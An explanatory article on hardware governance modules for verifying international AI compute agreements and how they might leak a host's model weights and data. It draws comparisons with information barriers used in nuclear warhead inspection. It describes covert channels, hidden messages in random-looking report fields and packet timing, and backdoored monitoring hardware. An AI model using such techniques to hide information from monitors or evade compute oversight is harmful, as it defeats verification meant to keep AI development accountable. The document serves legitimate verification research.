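# Keeping a jointly inspected AI governance module from leaking the host's secrets

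## What the module does and what the host fears

An AI governance module is a device, separate from the AI chips in a data center, that monitors how the operator uses those chips and reports whether that use follows an agreed rule. Researchers have proposed such modules mainly for agreements between rival states, because a government that limits its own AI development wants evidence that its rival is doing the same. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six broad ways to check. Two use monitoring devices attached to the chips; the others rely on features inside the chips or on people, such as whistleblowers. The idea has since found support in the industry. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to back work on tools for pacing automated AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed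 for the US & China* by Amodo, an engineering firm that builds such tools.

A device that can check a rule may also be able to steal a model. Suppose that two rival states, A and B, agree that certain large data centers may run finished AI models for customers but may not train new ones. Each state opens one data center to the other. In A's data center, A is the host, whose machines and work are inspected, and B is the inspector, which may also want to spy. In B's data center the roles swap. (Much of the technical literature calls the host the "prover" and the inspector the "verifier".) A module in each building records, for example, the traffic on the network cables or the power that the chips draw. It sends out a short daily report whose contents, called the declared output, both states have agreed on. Everything else the module picks up should stay in the building.

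In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose using an auxiliary processor to do the work of a neutral inspectorate. The processor, which they call flexHEG for short, sits beside an AI chip inside a tamper-proof case. They concede that an inspectorate would be simpler, but think it extremely difficult to find one that all the major powers would trust.

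### Why a simple rule leads to secret data

Baker and colleagues give several reasons why B can't check the ban on training from outside by testing the AI products that A sells. Such tests reveal nothing about systems that A keeps for itself, a dishonest operator may recognize a test and behave well until it ends, and a model's answers are a poor guide to how it was trained.

So B has to look at the computing itself. To prove that it did not train a model, A must account for everything its chips did. In this process, called compute accounting, A declares its work and B checks that the declared work adds up to roughly what the chips could have performed. A matching total is weak evidence on its own, because A could invent the entries. Someone has to test a sample of them, typically by rerunning parts of the declared work to see whether the results match, which requires the actual model and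 inputs.

The most valuable thing B could take is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because whoever copies them has the model. The code is nearly as valuable, since it contains methods a rival could use to train its own model. B could also take the training data and the customer traffic, meaning the questions people send in and the answers they get back. That traffic may contain the secrets of firms and agencies that had no part in the agreement. What the site does, for whom, and with how many chips are also secrets, and encrypting the data does not hide them. Baker and colleagues think that a reading as coarse as power draw may be enough to distinguish developing a model from deploying it.

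These secrets differ greatly in size. For example, a model with a trillion one-byte weights fills a terabyte, which would take about 2,500 years to leak at 100 bits per second. At the same rate, a 256-bit decryption key would leak in under three seconds. A host that has made stealing its weights impractical may therefore still have left most of its other secrets unprotected.

### How a secret gets out

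Information can leak through the module in three ways. The first is the declared output, which may reveal too much even when everyone follows the rules. If the daily report gives the exact number of operations the chips performed, B learns the scale of A's business. If it shows only that the number was below the limit, B learns little more than that A complied, which is why Petrie and colleagues favor this vaguer report.

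The declared output may also carry a hidden message. Suppose every report ends with a random number, as many security protocols require. B's engineers could have built the module to choose numbers that look random but spell out a key or a piece of code, a few digits a day, and A would still see a valid report. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example, a text in which the second letters of the words spell out a hidden message. It also cites earlier work that hid data in the padding that brings short network packets up to their minimum length.

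Information may also leave by routes other than the agreed contents. The module might contain a small radio transmitter or put a faint signal on the power line, and a technician might walk out with a memory chip. The permitted cable can also carry hidden information. A fiber link that carries data in the brightness of light can carry more in the light's polarization if nobody checks it, and a module could encode information in the timing of an acceptable report by sending it a few thousandths of a second early or late.

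Hidden messages and undeclared routes are both covert channels, which are ways of passing information that the agreed design does not allow. A side channel is a physical effect, such as timing, power draw or radio emission, that carries information about a computation, whether or not anybody intends it. For example, a chip draws more current when it works harder, so someone who measures the current can learn something about the computation. A side channel is also a covert channel when somebody deliberately uses it to send information, for instance by making a chip work in bursts so that its current encodes a message.

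### The inspector's opposite fear

B worries that A will cheat. A's staff control the building and the chips, and if they want to train a forbidden model, they can feed the module false records, route work around it, or open and alter it. They can also use covert channels, such as smuggling out the results of undeclared work inside innocent-looking traffic. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway for the cables between a data center and the outside world, mainly to stop the host from doing this.

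The design uses hash commitments to guard against false records. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of digits. The same file always yields the same string, the slightest change yields a different one, and with a good function nobody has a practical way to construct a second file that matches. By handing over the string today, A commits to the file without revealing it, and cannot substitute a cleaner version when B asks about it in six months. In the gateway design, B receives only these strings. B later challenges some of them, and A must supply the matching data to a separate secure facility, which checks the data without showing them to B.

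B does not need to challenge every record. If a fraction p of the records is false, then k random challenges hit at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 challenges would have a 96 percent chance of exposing misreporting of one record in a thousand, however much traffic the data center handles. The method cannot detect a message that A's staff hid in the timing of packets, because a hash fixes only the contents of a record and the message was never in the record.

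Measures that protect one side tend to disadvantage the other, and some give one side a way to harm the other. If A encrypts the data that travel between its chips, neither a thief tapping the cable nor the module can read them without the key. Baker and colleagues note that a network tap is useful only if the data are unencrypted or the host shares the key. If the module encrypts its reports so that only B can read them, A can no longer check what they contain. A tamper-proof case that keeps A's engineers from altering the module also keeps them from seeing what it does. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a more serious risk in proposals that would let a chip run only while it holds a current operating license. If one bloc built that mechanism with deliberate flaws, it might use them to restrict the other bloc's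 chips in ways nobody had agreed to.

Measurement poses the same problem. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) considers an inspector who has little more than power readings. The energy an operation uses depends on the numbers involved and their format. The host can choose both for any work it hides, so the readings can't rule out undeclared computing. The inspector can reduce the amount that could go undetected by reading the operands, the numbers the chips actually processed. In an AI data center, those include the model weights and customers' data.

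### Backdoors and the H20 dispute

Baker and colleagues warn that, without strong precautions, network taps and analog sensors could come with "hidden functionalities for espionage or sabotage". Sabotage gets less attention than it should. They suggest keeping the devices off the internet, partly so that the devices cannot easily send data to the inspector, and partly so that the inspector cannot easily send one message to many devices at once, which could help a saboteur. Their other precautions include shared designs and physical scans, which they admit would be challenging.

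The flexHEG proposals address this fear but do not remove it. Petrie and colleagues require a fully open-source, auditable design. In David Dalrymple's original version, the device would report nothing to any authority, and its rules would prevent later updates from adding such reporting. Petrie and colleagues judge the restriction on updates most likely infeasible, at least in early versions, because somebody would first have to define "backdoor", "kill switch" and "phoning home" precisely enough for firmware to enforce. They aim instead for a device whose basic functions do not depend on phoning home. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the companion volume on engineering, says that designers must build trust that the added processor has no backdoors. An open design helps, but Aarne and Petrie note the long-standing speculation that the US National Security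 Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two published encryption standards.

A dispute over an ordinary commercial chip, Nvidia's H20, gives some idea of how such suspicions play out between governments. Nvidia developed the H20 to comply with US restrictions on chip exports to China. The Trump administration blocked its sale there in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. About two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts as saying Nvidia had mature technology for tracking, locating and remotely disabling its chips. The regulator also pointed to a call by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. A bill to require them, the Chip Security Act, had been before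 Congress since May.

Nvidia denied the charge at once and repeated the denial in a post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The post also argued that hackers could exploit a built-in kill switch, whoever held the key.

Neither side proved its claim in public. CPO Magazine observed at the time that no public evidence supported the accusation, and none seems to have come out since. The manufacturer's denial does not establish what the hardware contained. A later report concerns what Nvidia could build rather than what was in the H20. In November 2026, Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relayed an MIT Technology Review report in which Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, recalled Nvidia staff telling him privately that they could implement the tracking safeguards. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

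The summons was a mild step, since Chinese law does not normally treat one as a penalty, as Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains. Within two weeks, though, the Chinese authorities were discouraging firms from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). It is unclear how much the backdoor accusation contributed to this, because Beijing was in a trade dispute and may have had other reasons to want the chip out of its offices. The motive may not matter much to the designers of a governance module. A regulator made a serious accusation against a mass-market product without publishing technical evidence, and the maker could offer little in reply except its word. A device built to watch a rival's data center will attract the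 same accusation, sincere or not, and its designers will need a better answer.

### What exists so far

Most of this technology exists only as designs. In mid-2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that many of the devices and methods they surveyed had yet to be built or stress-tested. Petrie and colleagues expected that very strong physical security and sophisticated checking protocols could take several years to develop. The gateway of Cankaya and colleagues is a design specification from June 2026. They estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

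Some hardware work had begun by the summer of 2026. Amodo was building a pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, with network taps and a system that checks declared work by recomputing it. Lucid Computing, a startup, was running a testbed on racks of H100 servers. There, a government-funded red team, whose job was to attack the system, controlled the test plan and published its results, including failures. This description is the builders' own, and it mentions no test of whether the monitoring devices could leak the host's secrets.

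## Information barriers in nuclear warhead inspection

Nuclear arms negotiators have faced the same conflict between checking and secrecy for decades. Suppose a treaty obliges a state to dismantle a hundred warheads. The host state presents a hundred sealed containers, and the inspector has to decide whether each one holds a real weapon, because the host could hand over decoys and keep its real warheads. The host can't let the inspector look inside, since the amounts, isotopes and arrangement of the nuclear material are among its most closely held secrets. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, add that such details could help others improve their own weapons, or help an adversary model the host's.

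Treaties between Washington and Moscow avoided the problem by limiting things that are easier to count, mainly missiles, bombers and submarines. The last of them, New START, expired in February 2026. According to Kowitt and colleagues, no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement with another state. The methods below therefore come from laboratories and exercises.

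### From detector to light

Plutonium and uranium emit gamma rays, which a detector can pick up through the wall of a container. The spectrum, a plot of how many rays arrive at each energy, depends on which isotopes are inside, how much of each there is and how they are arranged. It therefore contains both the evidence the inspector wants and design information the host wants to hide. An information barrier is electronics or software that takes in the spectrum and shows the inspector only an agreed result, usually pass or fail.

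Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, built a barrier around an Apple IIe home computer, and its steps are simple enough to follow. A gamma ray strikes a crystal of sodium iodide and produces a flash of light. A sensor turns the flash into a voltage pulse, whose height reflects the energy of the ray. A converter turns the height into a number from 0 to 255, and the computer adds one to the tally for that number. After 262,144 rays, which takes two or three minutes, the computer has a spectrum. It lines this up with a known peak from a weak calibration source, merges the 256 tallies into 12 broad bins and compares the bins with 12 reference values:

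χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Here Mᵢ is the count in bin i for the inspected item and Tᵢ is the reference value for the same bin. Different items give a higher score than identical ones, so the inspected item passes if its score is below a limit the parties have agreed on. The prototype used a monitor, but Kütt and Glaser expect a field version to show the outcome with a few lights.

### Attributes and templates

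The barrier needs something to compare the measurement with. Under the attribute approach, the parties agree on properties that a warhead should have, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. American researchers built a system that checked six attributes. Their work supported the Trilateral Initiative, a program of the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency that ran from 1996 to 2002. An attribute barrier handles secret data during the measurement, but between inspections it needs to store only the thresholds.

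Those thresholds are also its weakness because, once the parties have set them, the host knows exactly which substitutions will pass, as Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in the 2012 conference paper *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. Tighter thresholds would catch more decoys but reveal more about the weapon. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2018), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, warn that the list of attributes may itself be sensitive, because it has to describe real warheads. The list may also be incomplete, since rough slabs of plutonium could have the right mass and isotopes without being a weapon.

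The template approach compares each item with a warhead that both sides accept as real. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (Hecla and Danagoulian, 2017) describes how inspectors might get one. They arrive at a missile base unannounced, choose a warhead at random from a missile on duty and stay with it until it reaches the inspection site. A state that relies on its missiles for deterrence is unlikely to have armed them with fakes. A decoy then has to match a real weapon in detail, which is much harder than meeting a few thresholds.

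The drawback is that the machine has to store a secret, the reference measurement, from one inspection to the next. Even a condensed version is revealing. In *Science & Global Security*, Glaser et al. reduced the spectrum of a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball to 12 numbers and noted that the corresponding 12 numbers for a real warhead would typically count as highly sensitive.

### Who handled the box last

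The host must be confident that the barrier leaks nothing, and the inspector must be confident that its light reflects a genuine measurement. Specialists call the process of establishing the host's confidence certification and the process of establishing the inspector's confidence authentication. Vavrek and colleagues observe that a hidden backdoor could let an inspector extract the secret or let a host produce a false pass.

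Princeton physicist Alexander Glaser says that when Russian inspectors visited the United States in the early 2000s, the only confirmation they saw that weapon components were real was a green light. One inspector replied that the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery, according to a text published by the Lifeboat Foundation.

Even if the design is sound, the inspector has to trust the particular box used in the inspection. Glaser and colleagues expect the equipment to stay with the host before use, which gives the host an opportunity to tamper with it. If the inspector brings the box instead, the host has to worry that the inspector has tampered with it. After the inspection, the inspector may want to take the box away and examine it, but the host won't want to let it go because it has just processed a secret. Kütt and Glaser wrote in 2019 that after thirty years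 of research no system had satisfied both parties at once.

Random selection helps the host catch doctored instruments. Kowitt and colleagues describe a scheme in which the inspector supplies n copies of the instrument, the host takes apart all but two, and the parties use those two interchangeably. They put the chance that a malicious substitution goes undetected at 2/[n(n − 1)], or about 2 percent for ten copies. But that is the chance that, if two copies are doctored, both escape disassembly. A single doctored copy escapes with probability 2/n, or 20 percent for ten copies, and a spy may need only one.

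Another approach is to divide the supply of parts. Sandia National Laboratories' TRIS system, designed more than twenty years ago, handled secret data on a "red" computer and communicated with the user through a separate "black" one. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* extends that design by having the red hardware and the firmware provided separately. The host provides the red hardware, so it knows the origin of every circuit that handles its secret data.

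### What Britain and Norway learned

In 2007 the United Kingdom, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began the first collaboration of its kind on these problems. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the two teams developed their barrier without discussing any information that could help someone build a weapon. Their first prototype tested for cobalt-60, a stand-in that reveals no weapon secrets. The second measured the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 in a sample. It showed only whether the ratio exceeded an agreed threshold for weapons-grade plutonium, and did not reveal the exact ratio, which a host might regard as secret.

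The device was light, ran on batteries and used standard commercial components. In the autumn of 2012 the teams tested it at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, on plutonium samples of a few hundred grams. They then changed the analysis to make it more accurate and tested the device again in 2014 on internationally recognized standard samples. They also wrote the software twice, once in the high-level language Ada and once in assembly code, which is much closer to the processor's instructions, to find out whether one version would be easier to authenticate.

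By 2015 the barrier could identify weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory. The two governments still called it a research tool and said several factors would make it difficult to use in real inspections. One open problem was how to interpret a pass or fail for an unknown object in a working facility, where nobody could check the result against the right answer.

Their exercises suggest why the facility matters. In December 2010, Norwegian experts played inspectors from the fictional state of Luvania at the Atomic Weapons Establishment in Britain, which stood in for a laboratory in nuclear-armed Torland. For security reasons, the hosts would not provide building plans or explain how the warhead containers were made. The inspectors therefore couldn't judge whether the hosts could fool the radiation detector, and they left without a suitable inspection strategy. *Human Factors in Verifying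 Warhead Dismantlement*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, describes an American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011 that also showed how easily inspectors' confidence can break down.

Norway and the United Kingdom recommend that the parties design the equipment jointly from the start, agreeing on what data it will collect, how it will analyze them, and every part of the hardware and software. They also recommend that the parties protect the equipment during deployment, use and retrieval. They found that authenticating a device to both sides' satisfaction and then keeping watch over it takes a great deal of time.

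### Old processors

Kütt and Glaser chose the Apple IIe because it is primitive. Its processor, the MOS 6502, has 4,237 transistors, while a modern one has billions. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, reconstructed its full circuit and built a working replica from individual transistors. "Scientists can literally check every transistor in the circuit," Kütt told Princeton Engineering for *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019).

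The chip's second attraction is its age, since a manufacturer in the 1970s could hardly have planted a backdoor to defeat a warhead inspection system that nobody had yet designed. The chip is also too slow to leave much room for hidden software. The whole program takes up about 4,000 bytes and needs less than 1,500 bytes of additional memory.

Kütt and Glaser measured a cobalt-60 source 150 times as the genuine item, then added a weak caesium-137 source and measured the combination 150 times as the decoy. The two sets of χ² scores did not overlap, so the scores were enough to tell the two apart in this test. However, the sources were small laboratory samples, and the pass/fail threshold of 100 was arbitrary.

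The argument from age holds only if the chip is a genuine old 6502. Factories still make the processor, and a determined state could make a doctored one that looks the same. Kütt and Glaser planned to look into X-ray microscopy and ways of proving a component's age. The parties would also have to check the machine's newly made circuit boards, which included a commercial power module and converter chip.

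### Measuring without recording the secret

Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted an inspection in which the sensitive data never exist in readable form. They explain the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags with the same number of marbles and wants to convince Bob that the numbers match without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, choosing a large random number for each pair and putting that many marbles into both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the totals. If they are equal, the bags held the same number, but Bob can't work out what it was because he doesn't know how many marbles were in the buckets beforehand.

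This is a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing except that the statement is true. In the warhead version, neutrons take the place of the marbles. The host shines a neutron beam through a warhead, which produces a pattern like an X-ray image that the inspector must not see. So before the inspection, the host privately exposes the detectors to a "negative" of the image.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, carried this out with detectors that contain no electronics. Each is a glass tube of gel full of tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when fast neutrons hit them. A detector with nothing in front of it would collect N_max bubbles, and the same detector behind a genuine warhead would collect N_ref. The host preloads the detector with N_max − N_ref bubbles. A genuine warhead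 adds N_ref, so the total is N_max at every position and the inspector sees a uniform image.

Random noise could still leak information, so its distribution matters. The preload and the exposure both follow the Poisson distribution, the usual law for counts of independent random events, so their sum is also Poisson, here with mean and variance both equal to N_max. The inspector could therefore have generated the same kind of numbers without measuring a warhead. This holds only if the host measures its reference image precisely, since errors in that image could leak information over many inspections.

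A dishonest host could preload detectors with the negative of a decoy. To guard against this, the inspector randomly assigns a set of detectors to each item, including the trusted reference. If the host presents n − 1 decoys and one genuine reference, and preloads a matching set of detectors for each, the chance that every set is assigned to an item it matches is 1/n. If a mismatch passes with probability β, the host escapes detection with probability at most 1/n + β(1 − 1/n), which is 0.19 for ten items and β = 0.1. Repeating the inspection reduces this risk. For one reference and one test item, slides by Glaser (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50 percent after one round and 95 percent after five.

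If the host tries to cheat and fails, the image is no longer flat and may show features of the real design. An honest mistake in preparing the preloads would have the same effect.

In the 2016 experiment, Philippe and colleagues placed two-inch cubes of aluminum and steel under a black hood, with a row of seven detectors behind them. They exposed each arrangement ten times to a beam of 14-million-electronvolt neutrons and added the results, for an expected total of 1,191 bubbles per detector. The table gives their test statistic, which grows as the seven totals move away from 1,191, and the probability that an item identical to the reference would produce a statistic at least that large.

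| Arrangement of cubes | Test statistic | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 6.60 | 0.474 |
| Left and right swapped | 453.35 | less than 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | 132.72 | less than 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | 87.80 | about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminum | 17.88 | 0.013 |

A rule that rejects items below a probability of 0.05 would catch the last decoy, but would also reject one genuine item in twenty. A rule set at 0.01 would accept the decoy. Philippe and colleagues suggest a tighter criterion or repeated tests for differences this small. They tested only one orientation and one neutron energy, and used no nuclear material.

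A more serious limitation is that fast neutrons behave almost identically in most of the relevant heavy elements. Hecla and Danagoulian argue that a host could replace weapons-grade plutonium with reactor-grade plutonium, or even depleted uranium, and the image would barely change. Researchers have proposed adding other neutron energies to fix this.

### The analog barrier of 2026

Inspectors can use slower neutrons to tell isotopes apart, because each isotope strongly absorbs neutrons at its own energies. Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, used this effect to compare a reference object with decoys. The host puts a filter of secret composition in the beam and leaves it there for both measurements. The inspector sees only the combined absorption of filter and object, which is enough to compare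 two objects but not to work out what either contains. In tests with molybdenum and tungsten in place of plutonium isotopes, measurements of about five minutes detected objects with the wrong mixture. A box disguised as a cylinder passed when measured from the front, but failed when the researchers turned both objects by 45 and 90 degrees.

That system recorded a complete neutron spectrum on digital equipment, which brought back the problem of trusting the electronics. In May 2026, Kowitt and colleagues reported a version with no digital processor, software or firmware in the signal path. It contains about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors, capacitors and single transistors, each around a centimeter in size. An inspector can X-ray them, test them or cut them open.

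The circuit selects neutrons by their arrival time. A source fires short pulses of neutrons, and a detector two meters away registers those that pass through the object. Slower neutrons arrive later, so arrival time indicates energy. Uranium-235 absorbs neutrons of about 8.8 electronvolts, which arrive roughly 56 microseconds after the pulse. A capacitor that charges at a steady rate from the end of each pulse acts as a clock. When its voltage is in the agreed range, the circuit lets the detector signal through. At all other times it shorts the signal to ground before anything can record it. Each detector pulse that gets through advances a counter, which displays the total in binary on a row of LEDs. Only 15 components carry the raw signal.

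The demonstration took place at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. A thin foil of uranium enriched to 91.7 percent uranium-235 represented the genuine item, a plate of depleted uranium represented the decoy, and strips of uranium enriched to 19.8 percent served as the secret filter. The researchers counted neutrons in two time windows, one where uranium-235 absorbs (54 to 58 microseconds) and one where neither isotope has a strong effect (95 to 105 microseconds), then divided the first rate by the second. On 4 September, the decoy produced 1,383 counts in 2,207 seconds in the first window and 2,918 in 2,243 seconds in the second, for a ratio of 0.482 ± 0.016. The genuine item, measured on two days, gave 0.372 ± 0.008. The difference is six standard deviations, which has about a one in a billion probability of arising by chance.

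Those figures exclude 3 September, when the neutron source was unstable and the gap shrank to about three standard deviations. Correcting for the drift widened it only to about 3.6, and the team needed a digital instrument to make the correction, although the design is meant to avoid such equipment. They propose an analog replacement. The test was also limited to two extremes of enrichment in very simple shapes. The circuit has not been tested on plutonium, realistic weapon parts, or decoys with the right material in the wrong shape.

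Kowitt and colleagues don't claim to have solved the trust problem. They give no procedure for certifying the parts, and the detector, power supply, cables and neutron source would also need checking. The inspector sees counts rather than a pass or fail result, so the host still depends on the secret filter to hide what the counts mean.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

A warhead stays the same from one measurement to the next, and a treaty could fix the method of measurement for years. AI rules would need more frequent revision. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that better algorithms can let a training run that stays within a computing limit produce the capability the limit was meant to prevent. The parties would then want to change what a governance module checks. They would have to alter the analog barrier's circuit by hand. A programmable module is easier to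 change, but every update gives both sides a new reason to check whether anything else has changed.

Checking AI work also takes far more computing than inspecting a warhead. The Apple IIe processed about 2,000 gamma rays a second and reduced them to 12 numbers. Rerunning parts of an AI workload to check it takes modern chips, which nobody can inspect transistor by transistor. Old processors or discrete parts might still be useful at the module's output, where a simple circuit could pass on a single agreed result.

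Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the model itself, whereas a warhead's spectrum gives only clues to a design, and the thief would still have to interpret them, obtain the material and build the weapon. The bubble detectors protect their secret by combining two physical exposures before anyone takes a reading, but an AI module usually receives its data in a form that a computer can copy perfectly. Cryptographic proofs about AI workloads try to provide the same protection mathematically. Digital records do give the inspector one advantage, because a hash commitment fixes a file exactly, while radiation measurements are always noisy and leave some room for a close imitation.

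AI inspection also lacks an obvious equivalent of the warhead taken from a missile on duty. A rule against training above a certain size is an attribute check, and the host knows what will fall below the threshold. Rerunning a declared job is closer to a template check, but the reference is the host's own declaration. A match shows that the declared work took place, but not whether the host also did undeclared work.

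A module would also report for years rather than hours. Daley warns that a series of harmless-looking summaries could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially when combined with satellite images and data on hiring and power use. The inspecting state could also store the reports and analyze them again with better tools.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more optimistic. The strongest inspection systems for nuclear materials, missiles and nuclear tests have had no known major failures, and states have tolerated foreign inspectors and equipment near sensitive sites. Baker argues that secrecy concerns about AI chips could become just as manageable if engineers develop secure inspection methods that preserve privacy. That is a large condition, because none of the successful systems had to read a warhead's secrets and keep them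 from the inspector, which is the task most like a governance module's. They counted missiles, tracked materials and detected explosions.

Some engineering lessons still carry over. It is safer not to record a secret than to record and guard it. When a device must handle raw data, its designers can confine the data to a few parts that both sides can list and examine, as Kowitt and colleagues did with their 15 components. Joint design and random selection matter as much for a module as for a radiation detector.

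The parties also need to agree in advance on what happens to the equipment after an inspection. A host is unlikely to let a module that has processed its model weights leave the building. The protocol of Philippe and colleagues partly addresses this problem by having the inspector choose at random which detectors to use and allowing the inspector to take the others home for testing. The inspector could likewise take home and test spare governance modules that had never been connected to the host's machines.

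## Limiting what the module can see

A module cannot leak secrets that never reach it. The parties can program it to discard any secrets it receives, but that program may fail or contain a backdoor. The host's first defense is therefore choosing where to attach the module.

An AI chip, or accelerator, works on data held in fast memory in the same package. Several chips share a server and exchange data over short internal links. Network cards connect the servers to each other, and a few cables connect the building to the outside world. Traffic decreases with each step away from the chip. *Part II* of the flexHEG proposals (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives rough figures for Nvidia's H100 chip: 3 terabytes a second between the chip and its memory, 900 gigabytes a second between chips, and 128 gigabytes a second on the route to the wider network. The comparison below draws mainly on that paper and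 on work by Baker and colleagues. In it, "gradients" are the corrections to a model's weights that chips exchange during training.

| Attachment point | What the module sees | Secrets it exposes | Rules it can help check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip or its memory | Weights, data and intermediate results in use | Nearly everything, including the model itself | Which model ran, how the host trained it, how many operations it took |
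| Network card | Traffic between servers, and possibly the chips' memory | Gradients, parts of the model and the layout of the cluster; with memory access, nearly everything | Which chips worked together, and whether they were training |
| Links between servers | The same traffic, without a route into memory | Gradients and parts of the model; if encrypted, only the volume and pattern of traffic | Limits on large training runs |
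| Outside link | Requests and answers | Customer traffic and the scale of the business, but normally not weights | Whether what leaves the building came from declared work |
| Power meter | Electric current or power over time | Busy hours, the kind of work and perhaps the model's architecture | Training or not; very rough limits on the amount of computing |

### Chips, network cards and cables

Reading a chip's memory would let a module directly check claims about a model's architecture. Baker and colleagues think that memory would be very difficult to tap from outside, because it shares a package with the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest plugging a device into a spare expansion slot and having it request the memory's contents. Nvidia's hardware permits such requests, but they pass through several other components, and a sophisticated host might be able to send back false contents. The device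 could therefore expose the host's weights and still leave the inspector unsure whether the readings were genuine.

Network cards are easier to replace, and Amazon already puts its own in racks of Nvidia chips. But a network card can often read the chips' memory as well as the traffic, so a host that accepts a modified card because it is willing to show its network traffic may also expose its memory without realizing it. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025, Nvidia's confidential-computing mode, a security feature that isolates the chip's data, blocked such reads by other companies' devices.

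A tap on the cables between servers has no such route into memory, but it copies around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds. Baker and colleagues therefore expect it to keep only a random sample or process the data as they arrive. Sampling reduces how much the module stores, but the module still receives all the data, and a doctored one could pick out the most valuable parts.

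For some rules, the inspector doesn't need to read the traffic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes physically limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to everything else. The slow connection can carry the text of requests and answers, but it is too slow for the gradients the group would have to exchange to take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building to check the wiring, but not to the host's code. The limit would not stop the 128 chips from training a smaller model among themselves. Scher and Thiergart also expect better methods of distributed training to make verification harder.

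### The flexHEG interlock

The most intrusive of the well-developed designs puts the module directly in the chip's data path. Petrie and Aarne call a component in this position an interlock. A guarantee processor, a small computer that checks whether the agreed rules are being followed, reads the data passing through the interlock. A tamper-proof or tamper-evident case surrounds both the interlock and the chip, and data and instructions can enter only through the interlock.

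Before a job starts, the host declares which chips will send data to which others. Each guarantee processor finds its partners on that list, obtains their public keys and sends them a new session key. Everything that leaves the case is then encrypted so that only the listed partners can decrypt it. This gives the guarantee processors a reliable record of which chips worked together. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, note that such a record helps verify claims about how much computing a training run used.

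The interlock gives strong evidence because the host can't easily feed it false data without feeding the same data to the chip. A device on a side port doesn't provide this assurance. The interlock also works without the inspector having to understand or trust the chip's internal design. And it captures the data flowing between chips, which matters because a single chip in a huge training run may appear to be doing only ordinary matrix multiplication.

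The interlock's position is alarming for the host because the model, code and data all pass through it on their way to the chip, and the guarantee processor controls the keys that protect them afterward. Each sender uses one session key for all its partners for efficiency. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a thief who compromised one module could therefore read everything transmitted by the senders whose keys it held. The interlock can also block data, so a hidden flaw could let the inspector disable the chips.

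The flexHEG design would do all the checking inside the case. The guarantee processor would produce only a signed certificate that the work followed the rule, and the host could decide whether to pass it on. This protects the host only if the processor does nothing else, so the design's safety depends on whether both sides can audit the processor. Some of the exposure is avoidable, however. In one version of the key exchange, each module requests permission to connect from an outside authority, which reveals the cluster's layout before every job. Another version avoids this by having each module look up the keys in a local table.

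An interlock has to keep up with the chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic to the wider network would take computing equal to about 0.5 percent of an H100's capacity, encrypting the links between chips about 3 percent, and encrypting the traffic to memory about 11 percent. They think the quickest way to build a working interlock may be to replace or reprogram the network card, but that version would miss whatever the chips exchange over their faster internal links.

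### A tap on the outside link

A module on the link at the edge of the building sees what customers see, the requests going in and the answers coming out. The weights cross this link only when the host moves a model in or out. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed for this position sends the inspector only hashes of the traffic.

In the default layout, the gateway itself can still read customers' requests and the answers they receive, because it sits just inside the point where the data center decrypts incoming traffic. That may be unacceptable to a host whose customers include its own government agencies.

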